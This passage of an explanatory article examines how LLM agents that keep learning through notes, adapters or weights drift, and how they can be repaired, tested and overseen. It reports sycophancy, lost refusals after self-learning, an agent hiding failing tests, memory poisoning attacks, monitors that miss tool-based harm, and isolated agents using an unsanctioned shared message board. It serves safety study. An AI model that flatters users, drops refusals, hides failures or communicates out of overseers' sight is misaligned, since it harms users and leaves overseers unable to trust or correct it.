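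Keeping only records doesn't remove the problem, because a record can contain a mistake too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs when researchers added noise to its initial memory, even though the memory stayed fixed.

### Copies that outlive the original

To find the skill, the developer needs its provenance, a record of which sources each memory came from. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone corrects or deletes a source, or when a tool changes. In six existing memory systems, 70 to 94% of the affected summaries, cached results and skills stayed in use. Their own method withdraws everything derived from the bad source, rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and puts an item back only if it passes a check. By design, this reduces that share to zero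 if the provenance record is complete. But it also leaves gaps in memory, because not every withdrawn item returns. After corrections in a test of tool use, only 45% of the candidates for rebuilding were put back into use.

A complete record of a memory's sources can be too broad to be useful. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counts everything the model saw while writing a memory as a source of that memory. But many harnesses load the agent's notes into every session, which would make the flaky-test note a source of everything the agent wrote afterwards. Withdrawing the note would withdraw all of that work too. Asking the model which notes it used would preserve more of the work, but could miss copies of the note.

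Private information spreads in the same way. In the paper's experiments, a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets verbatim into derived memories. Copies can also remain in the search index and in backups. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that products let users delete memories but reveal less about where derived memories came from. ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats and files separately.

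### Old facts beside their corrections

The developer might add a new note instead of deleting the old one: "The refund test is reliable. Investigate every failure." The agent may then read both. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated fact took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

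The test probably exaggerates the effect of age. In one example, the updated entry falsely named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated one correctly named Beaumarchais, so a model could fail by relying on its training. Still, a developer avoids this risk by deleting the old line or marking it inactive.

Irrelevant material lowered accuracy. When the harness retrieved about 34 statements instead of four, Qwen2.5's accuracy on all 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the larger set always included the current fact. Retrieving too little is also a problem. In Continual-ARC, the harness often failed to show GLM the rules it had saved.

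Often a stored fact becomes outdated without anyone stating the correction. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such cases, such as a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right. In the simpler cases, it recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked about them directly, but objected only 30% of the time when a request assumed the old fact still held.

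A more basic problem is failing to mark outdated entries for updating. When new information arrived, a memory system called LightMem found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries. The researchers' own prototype, which identifies expired entries as it stores new ones, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. They built it with this benchmark in mind, and newer models may need less help. At the web shop, fixing the double-refund bug would similarly make the agent's memory outdated. Any later failure of the test would have a new cause, but the developer might not think to tell the agent about the fix.

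### The same lesson in an adapter and in the main weights

If the developer trains an adapter on successful sessions, many of which include an ignored test failure, the agent may learn to ignore such failures. Its average score might even rise, because it would spend less time on failing tests. She would notice the fault only if her regression tests included an intermittent failure with a real cause.

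If an adapter has learned a false lesson, such as ignoring a failure, an engineer can't find it by searching the adapter. She can run the same task with the adapter on and off. If the model ignores the failure only with the adapter on, she can look for the cause in the adapter's training examples, assuming she kept them. Unloading the adapter removes the false lesson in one step, but it also removes the good ones. To get those back, she has to remove the bad examples and retrain.

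The main weights have no such switch, and there is no single record to delete. Subtracting the bad update doesn't work either, because later training started from the weights it had changed. Suppose both weights in the two-weight model start at zero. Training on the old task, with input (1, 1) and answer 2, moves them to (1, 1). Training on the new task, with input (1, 0) and answer 0, then moves them to (0, 1). If the old task turns out to be a false lesson, subtracting its change of (1, 1) leaves (−1, 0). The model now answers −1 on the new task, although it would have correctly answered 0 if it had never learned the old one.

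The order of training matters too. Training on the same tasks in reverse order would have ended at (1, 1). HaMo also kept less of its science skill under one domain order than another, although each order was run only once.

The developer can restore the version from before the bad update and repeat all the later training without the bad examples. She can also train the model to investigate intermittent failures, but this may damage its other abilities and possibly undo some of its safety training. Either way, she has to clean the notes and the weights together, because a model that has learned to ignore these failures may write the deleted note again, and an old note can mislead a repaired model. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes a method that removes information from both the notes and the weights.

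### OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where user memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

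OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the favourable results. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because the training had rewarded the model for pleasing users.

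OpenAI changed both the harness and the weights to repair the problem. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Because it had kept that version, it could act before it fully understood the cause. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, and restoring weights can't remove anything that ChatGPT's memory saved from conversations in those days.

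### Stored information and agreement with users

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how memory affects sycophancy. They collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a memory profile of the student. Another model judged whether each answer found any fault with the person asking. Profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect isn't inevitable. Invented conversations unrelated to the student also made two of the models more agreeable, which suggests that part of the effect doesn't depend on information about the user.

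In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and tested 14 models. Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it.

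They also examined three sets of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often, by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 points, and often when agreement was appropriate. This fits OpenAI's view that user ratings were only part of the cause.

Neither study tested coding agents, but the web shop's owner could have a similar influence. If the agent's memory records that he finds the refund test annoying, the agent may accept his suggestion to skip the test. He might also say, "We agreed last week that this test is flaky," when they hadn't. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions like this to test whether a model goes along with memories it doesn't have.

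### Repair tools and their gaps

Some products already have good tools for repairing notes. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory in Claude Managed Agents creates a version that nobody can alter. Developers can see which agent and session a memory came from, restore an earlier version, remove sensitive text from the history, and make a shared store read-only. Ordinary Claude users can view, edit and delete memories by topic, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. *ChronoMem* (2026) restores an agent's whole memory to an earlier state.

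Weights have fewer tools, mainly regression tests, staged releases and removable adapters. All of these have gaps that the flaky-test lesson could slip through:

| Tool | Use against the false lesson | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Shows which session wrote the note | Doesn't show whether the note is true |
| Restoring one file | Removes the note | Leaves the skill derived from it |
| Restoring the whole memory | Removes the note and the skill | Also removes good notes written since |
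| Read-only store | Keeps agents from adding the lesson | Keeps them from correcting a person's mistake |
| Human review of changes | Lets a person reject the note | The note looks plausible to anyone who hasn't investigated the test |
| Regression tests | Show losses in tested abilities | Miss abilities nobody tests |
| Staged release | Limits how many users the lesson reaches | Can end before rare or delayed harm appears |
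| Removable adapter | Removes the trained lesson in one step | Leaves notes the agent wrote while using it |

Staged release can miss rare faults. Suppose the lesson causes a double refund in one in 10,000 sessions, and the developer gives the new version to 5% of 100,000 daily sessions for two days. Over those 10,000 sessions, she should expect one double refund, but there is a 37% chance that none occurs.

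Better notes would prevent some of this work. Thomas recommends separating confirmed decisions from guesses and keeping the document that justifies each rule. The agent would then have written, "The refund test failed once and passed on a rerun; cause unknown," and a later session would have had a reason to investigate. The agent can still mislabel a note, however, and an attacker who plants a false line could label it as confirmed.

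### Testing an agent that has a history

Two copies of one model with different notes are different systems, so a good test result for one doesn't guarantee the same for the other. A supplier that tests a new model with an empty memory hasn't tested the agent that the web shop uses. Jain and colleagues warn that tests without history can greatly understate sycophancy.

A minimal test would have five parts:

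1. Copy the agent's memory and freeze the copy, so that the test doesn't change it.
2. Run the same tasks with that memory and with an empty one, as a reset baseline.
3. Include tasks that the agent handled months ago.
4. Repeat every run several times.
5. Plant one intermittent bug and one test that really is flaky.

The old tasks show whether memory has become harmful. With invented figures, the results might be:

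| Success on the same old tasks | With memory | Memory wiped | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| June | 72% | 74% | −2 points |

The agent with memory now scores eight points lower, while the model without memory scores four points higher, perhaps because the supplier replaced the model. The effect of memory has therefore fallen by 12 points, so the developer should look at what the agent wrote to memory between March and June. If the version history contains 64 changes and one of them caused the fall, she can restore the memory to its state after the 32nd change, test again, and keep halving the range. She would find the change in six rounds, provided each round has enough runs to distinguish a real drop from chance.

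Wiping an agent's notes doesn't remove a lesson from its weights, so a baseline with the notes wiped can contain the same fault as the agent. If the weights have changed too, the tester also needs to run the old weights with and without the notes.

To see which other memories the agent could have formed, she has to start several copies with empty memories and give them the same tasks, because repeating runs with one frozen memory can't show this. If one history in ten produces the flaky-test lesson, there is a 59% chance that none of five copies would learn it, and she would need 22 copies to reduce that chance to about 10%. She should also look at the worst copy's score, because four copies that score 90% and one that scores 50% average 82%, which could be mistaken for the score of a healthy agent.

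The planted bug and the flaky test show whether the repair worked. An agent that has lost the false lesson should investigate the bug, but it shouldn't spend hours looking for a fault in correct code whenever the flaky test fails.

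## Oversight and control of agents that keep learning

A test on a frozen copy of the web shop's agent shows how the agent behaves at the time of the test. Once the agent writes new notes, the result describes an earlier version of the system. This matters most for a supplier's safety promises, such as that the agent refuses to help with fraud or keeps customers' addresses private, because customers expect those promises to hold for as long as they use the agent.

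### Testing a system that will change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The evaluation result holds only while the system stays frozen, so new memories undermine it whether they are stored in files or in weights.

Monitoring after release has a similar weakness. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that developers set up monitors by studying the version they are about to release. After the agent has been learning for months, a monitor may flag things the agent now does correctly and miss faults that didn't exist at release.

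A supplier could fill the agent's memory with invented notes before testing it, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that chains of cause and effect that build up over months are hard to invent. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but this protects less if the agent can learn the same material after deployment.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting many copies of an agent through long histories with simulated users, pausing the learning at intervals to measure each copy's abilities and habits. Evaluators would then use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a customer's agent will change. Full tests after every update would be more direct, but they aren't feasible when each customer's agent learns something different.

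Such predictions may fail for some systems. Suppose two copies start out slightly different and each update multiplies the difference by a constant. If the constant is 0.9, half a percent of the difference remains after 50 updates. If it is 1.1, the difference grows 117-fold, and one copy's history is a poor guide to the other's. What an agent learns can also become hard to reverse, as with the flaky-test note, which stopped the agent from collecting evidence against it. Even if 100 simulated histories all end well, as many as 3% of real ones could plausibly end badly, which would be 300 agents for a supplier with 10,000 customers.

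Nobody knows yet how common either problem is. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test for both in today's memory systems. They also want developers to choose learning methods that keep small differences from growing or that pause when a monitor can no longer predict the agent's behavior. Developers would adopt these measures voluntarily.

### Herd's argument that memory changes goals

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives a reason to expect changes in an agent's goals as well as its skills. Alignment here means how well an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. His argument runs roughly as follows:

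1. Companies will pay for agents that learn. A person who could form no new memories might manage simple office work from written instructions, but few employers would want one for anything harder.
2. The methods already exist in limited form: summaries, retrieval and fine-tuning.
3. Some of what an agent learns will change how it applies its goals. An agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AIs count as people, and save that conclusion. It would then apply the same goals very differently.
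4. Developers can't easily block such conclusions without also blocking useful ones.

The argument depends most on the third step. A stored belief can clearly change what an agent does, but this doesn't show how often an agent would reach such a conclusion, or whether good training would make it reject one. Herd had little evidence in 2025. He mentioned chatbots that claimed to be self-aware, possibly because of ChatGPT's memory, but called these signals noisy and hadn't tried to reproduce them. He suggested experiments in simple text worlds, which wouldn't require very capable agents.

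The commenter plex replied that this is one of the main reasons most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd disagreed, arguing that a learning agent still has a language model at its core, so training and monitoring that model remain useful, though they probably leave a gap. Another commenter, gwern, wondered whether an upgrade to ChatGPT's memory that April involved training on each user's conversations, but later concluded that it only retrieved and summarized text and hadn't made a big impact. Herd has since become somewhat more hopeful about aligning models that keep learning, but still isn't very optimistic.

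### Refusals lost through notes and through training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments close to those Herd had asked for. It uses "misevolution" to describe cases where an agent's own learning leads to undesirable or harmful results without an attacker.

In one test, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests, with and without those strategies in its context. In another test, software searched for the best way to organize several calls to Qwen2.5-72B on coding problems, and settled on generating three answers and combining them. The combining step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, so this harmless-looking design could favor the most dangerous answer to a harmful request.

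| What changed | Harmful requests | Before | After | After adding a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Order of model calls | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Order of model calls | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instruction for the notes told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, which recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without enough reflection. Some of the loss might come from having any long coding text in the context. A run with unrelated text of the same length would show whether it does.

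They also gave seven leading models records of past jobs in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which some shortcut had earned good ratings. One medical agent had learned that reassurance pleases users, and advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases, or 51.4% when told to treat memories as references. No model gave an unsafe answer without memory. The experimenters wrote these records by hand for 40 cases, so the figures measure how easily such records can mislead a model, not how often an agent would collect them.

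A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service is closer to normal use. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. At the web shop, a monthly safety test could easily take place the day before such a change.

Changing the weights also made models less safe. Several models gave fewer safe answers after training on tasks they had generated themselves, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models tracked over 200 training steps. One model with seven billion weights gave safe answers 59.5% of the time after self-training. Extra safety training raised this only to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. A separate agent that operates a computer stopped refusing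 harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. Some of the self-trained models began as base models, which have had little training as assistants, so their results are a poor guide to how much safety a finished product would lose.

The experiments tested learning through notes and learning through weight updates on different models, so they don't show which is riskier. But they suggest that a tester should watch for sudden changes in an agent that learns through notes, even if its last ten tests went well.

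### A fairer comparison in 2026

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with one that never learned, much like a reset baseline, to separate the effect of learning from chance. Both worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The learning agent could change its standing instructions, how it handled memory, and its tools and skills, but not its weights. The experimenters then switched learning off and gave the agents new tasks that they could complete without doing anything unsafe.

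In the main result, learning agents failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while agents that hadn't learned failed none. The zero is largely due to how the tasks were chosen, because the software rewrote them in search of exactly this contrast. Across all 3,435 versions it tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the others 833 times (24%). Even this eight-point difference may be too large, because the search favored tasks that only the learning agent would fail. In 242 versions, only the agent that hadn't learned failed. On the final tasks, the learning agents also completed more of the work, 47.2% against 35.7%.

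On those tasks, changes to tools and skills led to failures most often (56%), followed by changes to standing instructions (39%) and memory (37%). One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to. The tool worked well on the job it was written for but exposed private data on a later one.

Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures from instructions and memory, but only 55% of those from tools, where the reasoning can look harmless even though the tool causes harm. Harmful outputs would be much rarer in ordinary use than in this sample. If one output in 100 were harmful, the monitor would raise about 1,035 alarms per 10,000 outputs, and only 71 of them would be correct.

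### Emergent misalignment

A change to the weights can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with the training task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. This effect, called emergent misalignment, didn't appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that writes insecure code without telling the user.

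Shao and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from misevolution because Betley's team chose harmful examples on purpose. An automatic pipeline could choose some by accident. If the web shop's agent hid a failing test and recorded the job as a success, a script that selects successful sessions would include that one. Training on many such sessions might make the agent dishonest about other things too. We don't know how many it would take, or whether ordinary logs contain enough.

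Harmless training can have milder side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares training on the job to an extra stage of training aimed at doing that job well. Developers can remove harmful examples before release, but they have much less control over what a model encounters on the job. Work changes people in similar ways, and those in sales or negotiation often become better at manipulating others. The essay suggests giving the model a little training in its intended character before each day's work. This might not be enough, since the seven-billion-weight model recovered little from its extra safety training.

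### Five questions about each kind of memory

The places where an agent can keep what it learns compare as follows on oversight:

| | Notes | Adapter | Main weights | Fast weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read it? | Yes | No, but they can switch it off and compare | No | No |
| Can they restrict who writes it? | Yes, with file permissions | Yes, by controlling the training data | Yes, usually to the supplier | Hardly, because everything the model reads can change it |
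| Can they delete one item? | Yes, if they find every copy | Only by retraining the adapter | Only by retraining from an earlier version | Only by restoring an earlier state and rereading the rest |
| Can they copy it to other agents? | Yes, to almost any model | Yes, if the base model is the same | Yes, as a whole new model | Yes, if the model is the same |
| Can they re-evaluate it after a change? | Yes, but it may change many times a day | Yes, before loading a new version | Yes, before each release | Only at moments when they freeze the state |

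Notes are the easiest to read, restrict and delete, but adapters and main weights have an advantage in the last row. A new adapter does nothing until someone loads it, so a developer can require it to pass a safety test first. A new note usually takes effect in the next session. The harness could hold notes back until they pass a test, but the agent would have to rediscover the message queue in the meantime.

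Fast weights do badly on nearly every row. A developer could save the state every hour and test the copies, but the agent might read thousands of pages between saves.

### Whether text memory is safer

Many people who work on this problem prefer that agents store what they learn as text. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* says it would be valuable to find ways to make text-based learning more attractive to developers. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much more severe when people can't read the updates and nothing limits how far the updates can move the agent from the tested version. With text, a filter can check what the agent has kept, and the developer can delete its memories if it drifts too far. One reader of the essay added that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its real values better than its answers do.

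But every failure in *SEABench* came from changes to ordinary files, and so did the lost refusals in the first experiment by Shao and colleagues. A developer could have read those files and still missed the danger. "Always include the full record" is sensible advice for an agent preparing a medical appointment, but it becomes harmful when an employer asks for the same person's availability. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have to foresee that request when the agent writes the note.

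There may also be too many notes to review. If a company runs 50 agents and each changes 20 notes a day, spending a minute on each change would take a reviewer almost 17 hours a day. Another model could do the first check, but it would also raise false alarms and miss some problems.

Even a complete set of notes doesn't record everything that has changed. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a test can log every update and still miss drift, because the agent's standard for choosing updates may have changed too. The web shop's agent might at first record only lessons it has tested and later record whatever earned it a good rating, though each note could look reasonable on its own.

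Text memory is therefore easier to inspect and repair, but these experiments don't show that agents behave more safely with it. To test that, someone would have to teach the same lessons to two copies of a model, one through notes and the other through weight updates, and compare how safely they behave.

### Notes that come from outsiders

An agent may save text from web pages, emails or support tickets, so an outsider can influence its memory without access to the files. Zhaorun Chen and colleagues reported in *AgentPoison* (2024) that planted entries could steer agents with an average success rate above 80%, although they made up less than 0.1% of the stored material. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most about 1%, so routine tests would probably not have detected the planted entries. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found models vulnerable to both contaminated memories and biased user feedback.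 Unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when the researchers removed the memory.

Shao and colleagues tested the same weakness with software that an agent might adopt as a tool. They hid malicious code in copies of popular projects and found that the best of six models refused only 7.3% of them. When instructed to check for safety first, that model refused 69%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often.

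File permissions protect more reliably than instructions do. The web shop could let the agent read support tickets but block it from saving their text to its lasting notes without a person's approval. It could also require approval for any payment, so that the agent couldn't send money just because of a false note about refunds. Outside text can also affect the weights if a developer trains on logs that contain it, and nobody can find it there by searching.

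### Faults that spread between agents

One agent's note can easily be shared with a thousand others, which helps when the note is right. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that some harmful goals would spread more readily than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its goals on to later agents, while most other faults give an agent no such reason. A few bad sessions could then turn a mostly well-behaved system into one that consistently works against its developers. Shared memory would make this easier, though no experiment described here shows it happening.

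Agents may also share information through places that nobody intended as memory. METR found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned shared message board in July 2026.

Correcting agents could make the remaining faults harder to find. Westover and Khandelwal helped write a scenario in which growing memories keep pushing agents out of alignment and developers keep correcting them, but can correct only the faults they detect. Suppose that in every round, 10% of the agents with detectable faults develop an undetectable one instead, and that those agents never change back (both assumptions are invented). After seven rounds, 52% of the agents have undetectable faults, even though each round of corrections seemed to work. Wiping the memories on a schedule, whether or not a monitor has found anything, would interrupt this process if the faults were only in the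 memories. It would also erase the good lessons, unless the developer restored them from a reviewed copy.

### Erasing a customer's data

Suppose a former customer asks the web shop to erase her personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives her that right in many situations, though the shop may have to keep her invoices for tax purposes. The shop normally has one month to respond. Someone can search the agent's notes for her name and delete the matching entries, along with any summaries and backups that contain her data.

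If the shop has trained an adapter on logs that mention her, it has to retrain the adapter without them. At the $100 per adapter assumed earlier, retraining separately for each of 1,000 requests a year would cost $100,000. Retraining once a month to cover all the requests received since the last round would cost $1,200 a year and could still meet the deadline. The shop can't retrain a supplier's main weights this way.

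Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove information without retraining, but it is hard to verify that they have worked, because a model can stop using knowledge that its weights still contain, as the work on spurious forgetting showed. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data from the model or use it to identify a person. The Board also noted that regulators may be able to order a company to erase a whole model. Removing names and addresses from logs before training takes much less work than any of these remedies.

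### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. The web shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants generally would.

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also address any loops that remain. If the screening agent rejects most applicants with career breaks and then learns from the records of people the company hired, few of those records will include a career break. The records will therefore seem to confirm the agent's rejections, much as the logs seemed to confirm the flaky-test note.

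Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes through learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For job-screening systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

The two articles don't distinguish between notes and weights. An agent that rewrites its own instructions could plausibly fall under them as much as one that retrains, although legislators may have had retraining in mind.

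These rules were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as job screening. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

A provider can't list in advance every note an agent will write, but it could specify which files the agent may change, which tests a new lesson must pass, and how far the agent's accuracy may move before learning stops. It is not yet clear whether regulators will treat changes within these limits as "determined in advance". Their decision could determine whether an agent that learns every day needs a new assessment once a year or far more often.
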